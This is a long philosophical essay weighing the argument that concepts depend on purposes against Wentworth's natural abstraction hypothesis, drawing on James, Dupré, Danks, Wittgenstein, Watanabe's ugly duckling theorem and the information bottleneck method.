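# Do concepts depend on purposes? The argument from telos against objective abstraction

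## The argument and the terms it needs

To apply a concept is to treat different things as the same. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one grouping is better than another because of the way the world is or because of the purposes of whoever does the grouping. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently joined the dispute because they want to know whether a machine built for one purpose will form concepts that people, who have other purposes, can recognise. The argument from telos (Greek for "purpose") starts from the observation that the differences people ignore vary with their aims, and its conclusion is that no set of concepts is objective.

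### Four trees

Take a plot of land with an oak, a lime, a yew and a larch on it. A botanist puts the oak with the lime, because both are flowering plants, and the yew with the larch, because both are conifers. A landscaper who has to hide a house from the road in January has a use only for the yew; the larch is a conifer but drops its needles in autumn, so it goes with the oak and the lime. A carpenter who sorts by how hard the wood is to cut puts the yew with the oak and the larch with the lime. All three are right about the trees. (Psychologists have set real tree experts a similar task, with less tidy results.)

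A *concept* is a way of grouping things that a mind or other process uses to predict or to act. It is not the same as a word. The timber trade calls wood from any broad-leaved tree a hardwood and wood from any conifer a softwood, so soft lime is a "hardwood" and very hard yew is a "softwood". A carpenter who says "hardwood" to a supplier is using the botanist's concept, but at the bench the same carpenter groups woods by how hard they are. A person's *ontology* is the set of all the concepts they use to model the world.

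Each of the three sortings is a *partition*, which puts every possibility in exactly one group whose members the user treats as the same. There are fifteen ways to partition four trees and 115,975 ways to partition ten, so logic alone does not determine which partition to use. An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. "Conifer" keeps the fact that a tree has no flowers but discards whether it is a yew or a larch, and nobody can recover that from the label. Every summary produces a partition, because possibilities with the same summary belong to the same group.

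*Telos* is the goal that a process works towards, whether or not the process has a mind. *The Purpose of Purpose*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, identifies purpose with feedback that optimises for a target. A sensor reads a system's output and signals to a controller, which adjusts the system's input until the reading matches the target. A thermostat works this way, and its telos is a set reading on its sensor. Its ontology has only two categories, too cold and not too cold. Two rooms with the same temperature at the sensor fall into the same category, however much they differ in other ways.

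The essay also attributes telos to things that contain no feedback loop of their own. A spoon has a purpose because a person shaped it in such a loop, and a neural network that only turns inputs into outputs has a purpose because the loop ran during its training. The term has to be this broad because the argument's conclusion covers everything that forms concepts, not only people, though one might object that this makes telos rather easy to have.

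### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The argument is against the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). LessWrong's reference page on the subject, *Natural Abstraction*, states the hypothesis as three claims, each of which could be false even if the other two were true.

One claim is about physics. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Write X for the detailed state of some chunk of the world, Y for anything far away from it, and f(X) for a summary of X. The summary is adequate if

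P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who already knows f(X) gains almost nothing towards predicting Y by learning the rest of X. (Wentworth's later work uses a more exacting notion, the natural latent.) For a gas in a cylinder, X runs to something like 10²³ positions and velocities, while f(X) is a handful of numbers. The gas law PV = nRT even ties pressure, volume and temperature together, so that for a given amount of gas any two of them yield the third. In slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth adds that something like this must hold pretty often for science to work as it does. Presumably the thought is that an experimenter who had to control for every molecule would never repeat a result. That is a decent reason to believe that good summaries exist for the things scientists study. It is a weaker reason to believe that a different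 sort of mind would study the same things.

A further claim is that these summaries are the concepts humans use. The stronger version, on the LessWrong page, is that the summaries are "exactly" the objects and concepts that humans typically use, while the weaker version, in the slides, is that "most human concepts" work this way. A concept like "weed", which means roughly a plant that the gardener does not want there, is a problem for the stronger version but not for the weaker one.

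The last claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same concepts. Convergence is *strong* if all capable processes reach the same concepts, and *weak* if many processes share a core of concepts but differ beyond it. The LessWrong wording falls somewhere between the two, since it claims only that "a wide variety" of architectures will learn "approximately" the same concepts. The weak form is much easier to believe but much harder to test, because a defender can call almost any overlap a core. It is worth arguing about only if its defenders give some indication of which processes share which concepts.

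The claim about physics is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence. Minds might converge in a world without good general summaries because they all wanted the same thing. They might also fail to converge in a world with excellent summaries, because each had a use for only a small, different part of them.

### A comment from 2023

The shortest statement of the telos argument is a comment under *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023), a LessWrong post that the language model GPT-4 wrote with feedback from Chris Leong. The post itself argues instead from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from their use in social practices, which he called language games. It concludes that abstractions vary and change because these practices do. Wentworth answered that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words,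 and that one word can refer to different natural abstractions in different contexts, as "hardwood" does. This answers much of the post, but not the objection that use also influences which concepts people form.

Another commenter was suspicious of the hypothesis "for different reasons", arguing that "concepts are contingent upon telos", meaning that they depend on what is useful to the process that creates the ontology. If they do, it seems that the project of finding natural abstractions should fail.

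The commenter then answers the objection by arguing that everything embedded in reality is embedded in the same reality, and that most processes share some telos. Most work to keep existing, because those that do not soon disappear, so most model the world in ways that help them survive. This might be enough to lead many processes to common abstractions.

The botanist, the landscaper and the carpenter sort the same four trees differently, so a single reality is not enough to produce shared concepts. People who share a world will share concepts only if the world leaves few good summaries to choose from, as Wentworth thinks, or if their goals overlap. The comment relies on overlapping goals.

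The commenter guesses that some weak version of the hypothesis is true and a stronger one is not. Many processes will develop certain abstractions because these are commonly useful, but the effect may be weaker than people hope, "especially at the fringes or under heavy optimization pressure". The commenter has a good reason for caution, which is that there are too few processes to examine that human goals have not at least indirectly shaped. If a network trained on human writing ends up with human concepts, for example, that is poor evidence about minds in general.

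Someone else in the thread drew the boundary of the core differently. They expected non-moral concepts to converge but not moral ones, because they thought infinitely many moralities are valid. Someone replied that this mixes two questions. If the hypothesis is true, it might supply the concepts people use to state norms, but people would still have to decide which norms to adopt. This seems right, since a logger and a conservationist can share the concept of a felled tree and still disagree about whether to cut trees down.

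### The steps

The comment moves from contingency to the sinking of the project in one stride. Spelled out, the argument needs more than that:

1. To use a concept is to group different detailed states together and ignore the differences among them.
2. Which differences a process can afford to ignore depends on its telos.
3. So every concept is *purpose-relative*: good or bad only with respect to some goal.
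4. So there are no *objective abstractions*, meaning abstractions whose standing the world fixes, whatever the goals of those who use them.
5. Processes differ so much in their teloi that they need different concepts.
6. So different processes will end up with different concepts.

Step 4 is about the status of concepts, and step 6 is a prediction about what minds will do. People who discuss the argument often go straight from step 4 to step 6, but step 6 does not follow without step 5.

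Those who hold that purposes make concepts accept the argument down to step 4. They need not expect every two minds to form different concepts. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood accepts that cognitive systems sometimes converge, and attributes this almost entirely to similarities in the systems themselves.

Wentworth disagrees with the argument at step 3. He can grant that a goal determines how much of a summary someone needs. But if only a little information about a thing reaches the rest of the world, then anyone whose goal concerns the rest of the world has to use that same information, and a summary that captures it is a good one whoever uses it. The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose what counts as "the rest of the world", Y.

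The commenter accepts the first four steps but rejects step 5. In this view, goals overlap because survival is useful to nearly everything, so concepts converge too, without being objective.

Wentworth's and the commenter's views are easy to confuse because they predict much the same thing in ordinary cases. Their predictions differ for a system with a strange goal in an ordinary environment, such as one that gains nothing from its own survival and whose goal concerns only one narrow quantity. Wentworth's view is that the world determines which summaries are good, so this system should still find most of the familiar ones, provided its goal extends far enough into its environment. The commenter instead explains the familiar summaries by shared pressures, in which case a system without those pressures has no particular reason to find them.

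### Three claims about goals

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims of different strength. The weakest is that goals determine which concepts a process holds. A stronger claim is that goals determine what counts as a good concept. The strongest is that goals determine what is true.

Hardly anyone denies that goals select which concepts people use. A landscaper could go through a career without the concept of a conifer. That reflects what the landscaper pays attention to, and it leaves open whether "conifer" is a good concept. Someone could judge concepts by a standard that doesn't refer to any trade, such as how much else one can predict about a thing from knowing that the concept applies to it. Someone told that an unfamiliar tree is a conifer can predict that it bears naked seeds, that it sheds its pollen on the wind, and that its wood lacks the vessels found in oak.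 The landscaper's concept, "hides a house in January," supports fewer predictions. So one can consistently hold that goals select concepts and that the botanist's concept is better regardless of anyone's goals.

A defender of the telos argument will answer that prediction is a goal like any other, and that someone had to choose which properties to count. That may be true, but it is an additional premise and needs its own defence. The fact that people hold the concepts they have a use for is not enough to establish it.

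Goals can determine which concepts are good without determining what is true. The American pragmatists William James and John Dewey are natural allies of the view that goals set the standard for concepts, and Winther's *James and Dewey on Abstraction* (2014) draws on them to describe abstractions as purpose-driven, partial and useful. But one of Winther's examples shows that an accurate label can be a bad one to think with. It may be true that someone is a murderer, but the label may still be a bad one because it so easily grows into a claim about the person's whole essence. Similarly, the landscaper's purposes explain why "evergreen" is worth having as a concept, but whether a larch is evergreen depends on the tree.

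Gordon Seidoh Worley defends a thesis that sounds like the boldest claim. According to a review of his book *Fundamental Uncertainty*, he holds that the truth that can be known depends on what we care about. The reviewer finds this only partially rational. The thesis might mean that caring directs inquiry, so that people come to know the truths they have a use for. That is the modest claim about selection, applied to beliefs instead of concepts. Or it might mean that caring makes statements true, in which case a landscaper's need for a screen would make it true that the larch has needles in January. According to the review, Worley supports the thesis by arguing that people make pragmatic assumptions which lead them to believe claims that help them reach their goals. Because this argument is about belief, it favours the milder reading.

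The telos argument depends on step 3, the claim that goals set the standard for concepts, but not on the claim about truth. Some of the most natural evidence can't establish step 3. If botanists and carpenters sort trees differently, or two networks trained for different tasks encode the same image differently, then goals have influenced which concepts they hold. Wentworth can accept that and still deny that goals set the standard.

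## The case that purposes make concepts

The idea that a concept is good or bad only for some purpose long predates the dispute over natural abstractions. Its classic statement is in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in the chapters on conception and reasoning. Later philosophers have added better examples and, in one case, a better argument.

### A sheet of paper

James calls a concept "really nothing but a teleological instrument", and thinks conceiving would have no point if the conceiver were not "a creature with partial purposes and private ends". While he is writing, the essential thing about the paper in front of him is that it takes ink. If he had to light a fire and had nothing else to hand, the essential thing would be that it burns. Endlessly many other descriptions are also true of the paper: it is thin, eight inches by ten, American, and a furlong east of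 a certain stone in his neighbour's field. On James's view, people call a property the paper's essence when it matters so much to their interests that they can neglect the rest.

To the objection that science finds out what things really are, James replied that water is H₂O no more deeply than it is something that dissolves sugar or quenches thirst. Chemists put H₂O first because they want to deduce as much as they can from a short definition, and that is a purpose too. A defender of the telos argument needs this reply against anyone who ranks concepts by how much they predict. I doubt that it settles the matter, because the structure of the molecule helps to explain why water dissolves sugar, but not vice versa. The chemists' purpose also differs from the others in that achieving it helps with so many other purposes.

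James also explains why anyone needs a partial view. A God who managed the whole universe at once could presumably see every part of it without emphasizing any. A person who tried to do that would stare vacantly at things and never do anything in particular. So in his account, people can't attend to everything, and their purposes determine what they attend to.

Concepts that depend on purposes are not arbitrary, because they can still be wrong for their purpose. James imagines turning down a piece of cloth because the colour will fade. A buyer who recognises an unstable dye in the colour has reasoned to this conclusion, while one who merely thinks that the cloth looks like the fading kind has not, though they may be right. Buyers need to predict fading because they want cloth that lasts, but chemistry determines that the dye predicts it and that, say, the pattern does not. Someone who sorted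 cloth by pattern for this purpose would therefore have a bad concept.

### Onions and lilies

John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, applied this way of thinking to the classification of organisms, most fully in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). He used plants and animals to argue against a view that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke had popularized in the 1970s. On that view, an ordinary word for a natural kind refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, and scientists discover what that nature is. This is at least plausible for "gold" or "water".

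The ordinary word "lily" doesn't correspond to any group in botanists' classification. The plants that English speakers call lilies fall into several genera of what was once the lily family, so the word can't name a single genus. It couldn't name that whole family either, because botanists also put onions and garlic in it, and English speakers don't call those lilies. Botanists have since used DNA evidence to break up the family and move onions and garlic to the amaryllis family. The word still doesn't match a family, because the belladonna lily is in the amaryllis family too.

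Dupré does not conclude that gardeners are confused about lilies. Gardeners care about large flowers, cooks care about flavour, and botanists now care about descent. The similarities each group relies on are real. Onions and garlic would contain the sulphur compounds that make them smell even if there were no cooks. Dupré calls his position *promiscuous realism*. It is realist because the similarities exist regardless of who is interested in them, and promiscuous because there are a great many of them, they cut across each other, and none is the right one for every inquiry.

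A biologist could reasonably claim that privilege for descent, which accounts for so many of the features that organisms share, but biologists often need to group organisms in other ways too. *Natural Kinds and Concepts* gives the example of "predator", which covers species across the animal kingdom that differ in anatomy, physiology, development and even behaviour. Philosophers have usually taken such variety to rule out a natural kind, because they expected its members to share a structure. *Natural Kinds and Concepts* replies that many of biology's natural kinds are heterogeneous. An ecologist who wants to know why there are fewer voles this year will find "predator" more useful than "descendant of the last common ancestor of weasels and owls", a group that also includes the voles.

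Dupré makes a good case that several groupings of the same organisms can all be real. But step 3 of the telos argument depends on their all being equally good, and he gives less support for that. Laura Franklin-Hall has replied to pluralists that some categories serve a very wide range of aims at once.

### Two ways to predict a harvest

Someone who believes in objective concepts can also dismiss the example of the cook, because cooks aren't trying to find out what there is. Scientists are, and if they need only one set of concepts, then examples from cooking show little. Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, blocks this reply by considering only goals that scientists have as scientists.

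His argument starts from the way people learn about higher-level objects, such as ocean regions, as opposed to the particles that make them up. Nobody can directly observe which of these objects exist. Scientists instead find the best theory of some domain and infer that the objects it posits exist. But which theory is best depends partly on what they want it for. Two theories of one domain could therefore each be the best for some scientifically respectable goal, yet posit incompatible objects. In that case, inferring what exists from the best theory gives two answers. Danks says that this pluralism arises simply because people can't know the world's objects directly, and that he needs no particular claim about cognitive limits, values or social structures.

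To show that this possibility really occurs, he distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Suppose scientists want to predict a target T from raw measurements R. They construct new variables C from R, for instance by averaging or adding. The constructed variables that best predict T from what scientists observe may differ from those that best predict T after someone intervenes and changes something.

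A made-up example with wheat, much simpler than anything in Danks, shows how a feature can predict the harvest without affecting it. The soil in a field is rich or poor in nitrogen, and the leaves are green or pale. The leaves are green wherever there is water deep in the ground, and that water also helps the crop. Green leaves therefore predict a better harvest, but dyeing pale leaves green does not improve it.

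| Soil | Leaves | Chance of a good harvest | Gain from fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Green | 90% | None |
| Rich | Pale | 50% | None |
| Poor | Green | 50% | 40 points |
| Poor | Pale | 10% | 40 points |

A grain dealer who only wants to forecast the harvest can count the good signs, which puts the two 50% fields in one group. A farmer deciding where to spread fertiliser has to separate those two fields but can group both kinds of poor field together, which would ruin the dealer's forecasts. Neither grouping is a finer version of the other. If only the harvest counts as far away, the dealer's summary passes Wentworth's test for adequacy, because once you know how many good signs a field has, learning which ones they are doesn't improve the forecast. Wentworth could fairly answer that the soil affects more than the harvest. But his condition, as given in the first section, is about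 prediction from observation, which is already a choice of goal.

Danks's first case study comes from simulations and theoretical analyses of causal systems of this general sort. He draws on a 2013 dissertation by Stephen Fancsali, who tried several standards for intervention, among them how large T would be afterwards and how much it would change. The incompatible ontologies appeared whichever aspect of T was being predicted. The second case study is about how to divide the ocean into regions. Danks admits that nobody can currently intervene directly on an ocean index (a number that summarises conditions in part of the sea), so scientists have to work out causes from records instead of experiments.

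Some later work on the ocean gives some support to both sides. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) applied an algorithm to maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific. It grouped temperature patterns by their relation to wind patterns, and the groups included El Niño and La Niña, the unusually warm and cool states already known to climate scientists. The researchers had given it no information about past occurrences of either. They contrast this with simpler methods, such as clustering the temperature maps without regard to the wind. As a follower of Danks will point out, the researchers did choose the relation to wind as the thing that mattered, but they didn't have to specify the boundaries between the groups.

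I think the most serious difficulty for Danks is that nobody has to choose between the dealer's grouping and the farmer's. Someone who records both the soil and the leaves has four groups, which serve both purposes. A single account of the causes (nitrogen and deep water both help, and leaf colour is only a sign of the water) explains why each coarser grouping works when it does. Philip Kitcher, who makes an argument similar to Danks's, leaves open the possibility that one unifying ontology might work best for all goals.

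One answer is that we can easily keep all the data when there are two measurements, but not when we are describing an ocean. But this appeals to cognitive limits, which Danks said he could do without. He could say instead that the full record doesn't determine which higher-level objects exist, because it contains all the candidates. He also considers combining the different standards for theories into one weighted score. That would restore a single best theory, but he knows of no concrete proposal for doing this and doesn't see what could justify any particular set of weights. This seems right to me, and it is the part of his case that an opponent would find hardest to answer.

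### Words in use

Ludwig Wittgenstein is the philosopher people cite most often on this side, although his later work is about something slightly different. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he illustrates his view of meaning as use with a builder who calls out "Slab!" to an assistant, who brings one. Understanding the word in this tiny language means knowing what to do when the builder calls it. The practice doesn't need a definition of slabs, and the same sound could have a different role in another practice.

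Wentworth's reply that his hypothesis is about concepts is a strong answer to an argument based on words. If two languages draw the line between "cup" and "mug" differently, their speakers may still be able to tell all the same vessels apart.

But the comment about telos in the same thread is already about concepts, and Wittgenstein would have agreed with it. Concepts, he writes, are "the expression of our interest, and direct our interest". His builder and assistant need to tell slabs from beams, but they have no use for telling apart two slabs with different veins of colour. Even if they had no words, they would still sort the stones for building. Wentworth's distinction therefore doesn't protect his hypothesis from differences in purpose, though it does protect it from differences in language.

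Wittgenstein, too, recognises that a concept's usefulness depends partly on the world. He remarks that putting a lump of cheese on a scale to fix its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Shopkeepers and customers have a use for the concept of weight because they want a fair price, but the concept works for them only because cheese is stable. Purpose and world play the same roles in James's example of the cloth.

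### The kettle

Gordon Seidoh Worley goes further than any of these philosophers. His *Fundamental Uncertainty* (Eureka Peak Press, 2026) is about truth in general, not only concepts, and concludes that truth is grounded in what people care about. Two lines of thought lead to this conclusion.

One argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Worley worked it out on his electric kettle while drafting the book. Like a thermostat, the kettle has a sensor in a feedback loop, which cuts the power when the water boils. The sensor only changes the voltage on a wire, but Worley argues that inside the loop this voltage is a tiny map of whether the water is boiling, because the kettle uses it to reach its goal. He calls that goal, a sensor reading of 100 degrees Celsius, the kettle's telos, and distinguishes it from the kettle's purpose, which is to make hot water, as its designers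 wanted. A toaster that never checks the bread has a purpose but, in his sense, no telos. People are many such loops stacked on top of one another, and their knowledge is a map for the same reason the voltage is.

The other line of thought is an old sceptical puzzle, the problem of the criterion. To find out whether a claim is true, a person needs a test of truth, but the claim that the test is a good one needs a test as well. Worley follows the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who set out three responses: take particular claims for granted, take a method for granted, or give up on knowledge. Worley thinks that all three involve assuming something without proof, since even the sceptic has relied on some standard to choose scepticism. In practice people make the assumptions that turn out to be useful, and what is useful depends on what they want. In a passage that a reviewer quotes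 from the published book, Worley concludes that "all we know is contingent on that for which we care".

He accepts that the world is a certain way regardless of what anyone says about it, and he calls this absolute truth. His claim is about relative truth, which is the accuracy of the words and signals that point to absolute truth. He expects different creatures to end up with nearly the same relative truths, because they live in one reality and an accurate map is useful for almost any goal.

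The kettle illustrates how a signal comes to be about something better than it illustrates truth. Suppose the sensor is faulty and reads 100 when the water is at 80. The power goes off, so the kettle has achieved its telos, but the tea is bad. The signal was false because of the water's temperature. Worley can say that the person who wanted tea belongs to a larger loop and will notice the problem, but they will notice it because the water was at 80 all along. So the loop can explain why the voltage maps boiling rather than something else, but the accuracy of that map still depends on the water.

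### Does caring make things true?

Criticism in the 2026 reviews mostly targets this point. TAG, in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, warns against thinking that people can make things true just by believing them. If truth is correspondence to the facts, and usefulness is something else, it is quite difficult to show that truth depends on what anyone cares about. This seems correct to me, and the problem of the criterion doesn't change it. An astronomer may choose a telescope because it is all the department can afford, but the number of Jupiter's moons doesn't depend on the budget. Likewise, people may choose their starting assumptions because they are useful, but what they discover with them may have nothing to do with usefulness.

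TAG also makes a concession that helps Worley. Nobody can compare a theory with reality directly. People can only check whether it predicts what they observe, and more than one theory may pass. Something other than the evidence then has to decide which theory people work with, and what they care about is an obvious candidate. But this is still a point about which theory people hold. If two theories predict the same observations and disagree about what causes them, at most one is right about the causes, even if nobody can ever tell which.

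In a review of *Fundamental Uncertainty*, S.K. objects that evidence pulls people's beliefs together more strongly than Worley allows, using the example of a coin with an unknown bias. To put numbers on it, suppose the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. Someone who started with no opinion will now put the chance of heads at about 70%. Someone whose initial confidence that the coin was fair was equivalent to having seen 50 heads in 100 earlier flips will say about 68%, and more flips will close most of the gap. S.K. grants that what people know depends on where they direct their efforts, but denies that the truth they find there depends on them.

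This is hard to dispute as a point about belief, but it doesn't carry over to concepts, because both people in the example have already agreed to sort the flips into heads and tails. A third person who recorded how far the coin rolled would never come to agree with them, however many flips they all watched. Shared evidence settles a question for people who are already asking it, but Wentworth and proponents of the telos argument disagree about whether different creatures will ask the same questions.

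*The uncertainty that matters isn't fundamental* accepts the slogan that truth is grounded in care, and instead disputes the importance of the uncertainty. Its author has a brother with coeliac disease, who could fall ill if a drink contains gluten. He asks whether there is gluten in the drink and doesn't argue about whether it is a tea or a tisane. I think this example weakens the slogan more than the author intends. Only the brother has a reason to sort drinks by gluten, but the host can understand the question, look at the packet and answer correctly without caring about gluten.

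Ludwig (2015) connects truth with purposes in another way, which is better than Worley's. *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* argues that statements about things like species, memory, depression or obesity are true or false only relative to a choice of ontology, and that scientists often make this choice partly based on values that have nothing to do with knowledge. For example, the World Health Organization sets the threshold for obesity at a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30, while Japan's obesity society sets it at 25. Someone with an index of 27 is therefore obese by the Japanese standard but only overweight by the WHO's. Where to set the threshold depends on which risks doctors want to detect and how many healthy people they are willing to alarm.

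In a sense, the doctors' purposes make it true that the patient is obese, because they determine what "the patient is obese" means. But once the definition is specified, whether the sentence is true depends on the patient's weight and height. Both sets of doctors can agree that the index is over 25 and under 30. Similarly, when a botanist and a gardener disagree about whether the belladonna lily is "really" a lily, they aren't disagreeing about any fact about the plant.

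The claim that goals determine what is true fails, except in the harmless sense that people decide what their words and concepts mean. The claim that goals determine which concepts people hold is easy to defend. James, Dupré and Danks have made a respectable case for the claim in between, that goals determine which concepts are good. Danks's version is the hardest to dismiss, because any scientist might have the goals he discusses within a single day. But all three argue mainly from examples, and a philosopher who looks for awkward cases will tend to find them. A more general argument would be needed to show that cases like lilies and ocean regions are typical.

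## Why no summary is best until something is chosen to matter

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a result of this more general kind, covering every finite collection of objects. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because, on one natural reading, it implies that a swan is no more like another swan than like an ugly duckling.

### Sixteen predicates

A predicate is a description that is either true or false of each object. In the simplest version of the proof, two descriptions that are true of exactly the same objects count as one predicate. A predicate is then equivalent to a list of objects, and every possible list counts as a predicate.

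The oak, the lime, the yew and the larch can each be on a list or off it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible lists, and each list is a predicate. "Conifer" is the list containing the yew and the larch. The list containing only the oak and the larch is also a predicate, although English has no short word for it.

Four of the sixteen predicates are true of both the oak and the lime. Both trees must be on the list, and the yew and the larch can each be on or off it, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities: the oak and lime alone, those two with the yew, those two with the larch, and all four trees. The count is the same for every pair, because the calculation doesn't use any facts about the trees. With n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, of which 2ⁿ⁻¹ are true of any given object and 2ⁿ⁻² are true of both members of any given pair.

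So if things are similar to the extent that they share predicates, all pairs are equally similar. Blumson calculates the degree of similarity in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* Of the sixteen predicates, four are true of both the oak and the lime, four of the oak only, and four of the lime only. The two trees therefore share four of the twelve predicates that are true of at least one of them, or one third. The proportion is the same for any two different things in any finite collection.

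The proof doesn't need to treat lists of objects as properties, which might seem like a trick. Blumson also counts predicates by what they entail, starting from the most specific descriptions available. A die has six of these, from "lands one" to "lands six", and joining them with "or" in every possible way gives 64 predicates, such as "lands on an even number". A one and a two share sixteen of these predicates, and so do a one and a six.

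### Which predicates count

Most people would deny that "is the oak or the larch" is a real way for two trees to be alike. Some philosophers have tried to turn this reaction into a rule about which predicates correspond to genuine properties, but Blumson shows that it is hard to find a rule that works. David Armstrong accepted properties joined by "and", provided something actually has them, but rejected properties joined by "or". Suppose a yew has the properties of being evergreen and being poisonous. By Armstrong's rules, "evergreen and poisonous" is also a property. But "evergreen" is logically equivalent to "evergreen, or evergreen and poisonous", which joins two properties with "or", so the rules exclude "evergreen" as a property. The rules are consistent only if each thing has a single property. Different things then have no properties in common, and everything resembles everything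 else to degree zero.

Blumson's own solution keeps all the predicates but gives them unequal weights. If a botanist gives "flowering plant" a weight of ten and every other predicate a weight of one, the predicates shared by the oak and the lime have a total weight of 13, while those shared by the oak and the yew still total 4. If a carpenter instead gives the weight of ten to "hard to cut", the two totals swap.

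Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman, who made Watanabe's point famous in philosophy, thought they depend on how important a property is to someone. David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever anyone cares about. Blumson doesn't decide between these views, and Watanabe's theorem is consistent with both. The theorem shows only that something must favour some predicates over others, so the telos argument needs the further claim that this something is a goal.

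Simplicity is another candidate, and it doesn't depend on anyone's goals. In *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, Imafuku (2025) treats predicates as computer programs that pick out sets of objects, and gives shorter programs more weight. A parameter that works like temperature in physics sets how much more. At low temperature only the shortest programs matter, so two objects are similar if it takes little extra code to get from one to the other. As the temperature rises, the weights even out, and in the limit the differences between objects disappear, as in Watanabe's theorem.

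But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, classed his ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Grue" needs a long definition in English, but in a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs a long definition with a date in it. Translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program. That number is negligible for a program that describes a whole ecosystem, but it may be large enough to decide whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter program.

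This gives little support to the telos argument, though. An arbitrary choice of language would count against objective abstractions, but a language is not a purpose. If simplicity determines the weights, concepts might be neither objective nor relative to a purpose.

### A bottleneck needs a target

People mostly want concepts for prediction, and there the dependence on a choice of what matters is easier to state exactly. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) observed that the problem of compressing a signal while keeping only what is relevant "is not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". For example, a transcript of recorded speech takes up far less space than the sound and keeps all the words, but it is useless to somebody who wants to know who was speaking.

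Their method relies on *mutual information*, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / p(x)p(y)],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero if the variables are independent. If Y is a fair coin flip and X reveals how it landed, it is one bit.

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of X that keeps all of X's information about Y. If someone flips a bent coin a hundred times to find out how bent it is, the number of heads is sufficient, and they can ignore the order of the flips. Wentworth's test for an adequate summary is an approximate version of sufficiency. A *minimal* sufficient statistic also discards everything it can without losing information about Y.

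According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. If X has finitely many values, though, grouping the values that lead to the same forecast for Y always produces one. But in realistic data nearly every value leads to a slightly different forecast, so the groups have one member each and the summary saves nothing.

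Tishby and colleagues therefore allow the summary to lose some information about Y if this makes it much shorter. They look for the summary T that minimises

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the amount of detail that T keeps about X, which counts against the summary. The second term is the amount of information T gives about Y, and β sets how much detail the user will accept in exchange for it. At β = 0 the best summary puts everything in one group. As β grows, finer distinctions become worth keeping. The user must choose both β and Y, and neither has a single correct value.

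Once the user has supplied them, however, the statistics of the world do the rest. In the older theory of lossy compression, the user also had to specify how bad it would be to confuse each signal with each possible stand-in, which amounts to choosing the relevant features by hand. Tishby and colleagues derive this from the relation between X and Y. In the optimal solution, the probability of assigning a value x to a group t is proportional to

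p(t) exp(−β D),

where D measures how far the forecast of Y from x differs from the forecast of Y from t. So values of X belong together if they have similar implications for Y. Chalupka and colleagues divided the work between themselves and their algorithm in the same way.

### Three fair bits

Two choices of Y can lead to best summaries that share no information, and three coin flips are enough to show this. Let X be three independent fair bits. One agent has to predict the first bit, another the second, and a third both. Set β at 2, so that each bit of information about Y counts twice as much as each bit kept about X. The table gives the value of the bottleneck formula for five possible summaries, and lower is better.

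| Summary | Bits kept | Task: first bit | Task: second bit | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | **−1** | 1 | −1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 1 | **−1** | −1 |
| First and second bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | **−2** |
| All three bits | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each single-minded agent does best by keeping only its own bit, even when randomized summaries are allowed. The mutual information between their two summaries is zero, so knowing how one agent classifies the state of the world doesn't help in guessing how the other does. In the wheat example, by contrast, the dealer's and the farmer's groupings overlapped.

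The agent with both tasks keeps both bits, and could explain either colleague's concept to the other. Its summary still isn't neutral, because it omits the third bit, which an agent with a different job would need. A summary has to leave something out, so only the full three-bit description suits every possible task.

### One particle in a gas

Coin flips are an artificial example. Wentworth's standard one is a gas, and in February 2024 Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, published a conversation in which he used it to put the telos objection to Wentworth. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction for people because they care about large-scale patterns, but that it would not be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particular particle.

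Wentworth disagreed. Suppose you have data on the gas now and want to predict where that particle will be later. Pressure, temperature and volume summarise, to a very good approximation, everything about the present state that bears on the later state. The particle's position is part of the later state, so these three quantities are still the right summary, even for this strange goal.

Soto replied that sorting the possible states of the gas by pressure is unrelated to sorting them by the particle's position. Knowing the pressure gives you no information about where the particle is, so tracking the pressure won't help you locate it.

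Wentworth's answer was that observers can't choose which partitions to track. They can make only the distinctions their observations allow, and those observations have limited precision. A gas is also chaotic, meaning that tiny errors grow very fast. In ordinary air a molecule travels nearly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision magnifies an error in its position by very roughly that factor. An error of 10⁻²⁰ of a molecule's width grows to a whole width in about nine collisions, which takes little more than a billionth of a second. After that, nobody can predict which molecule it will hit next. So an observer with realistic instruments can't predict the molecule's position any better than someone who knows only the pressure, volume and temperature, and can choose only whether to discard even more information.

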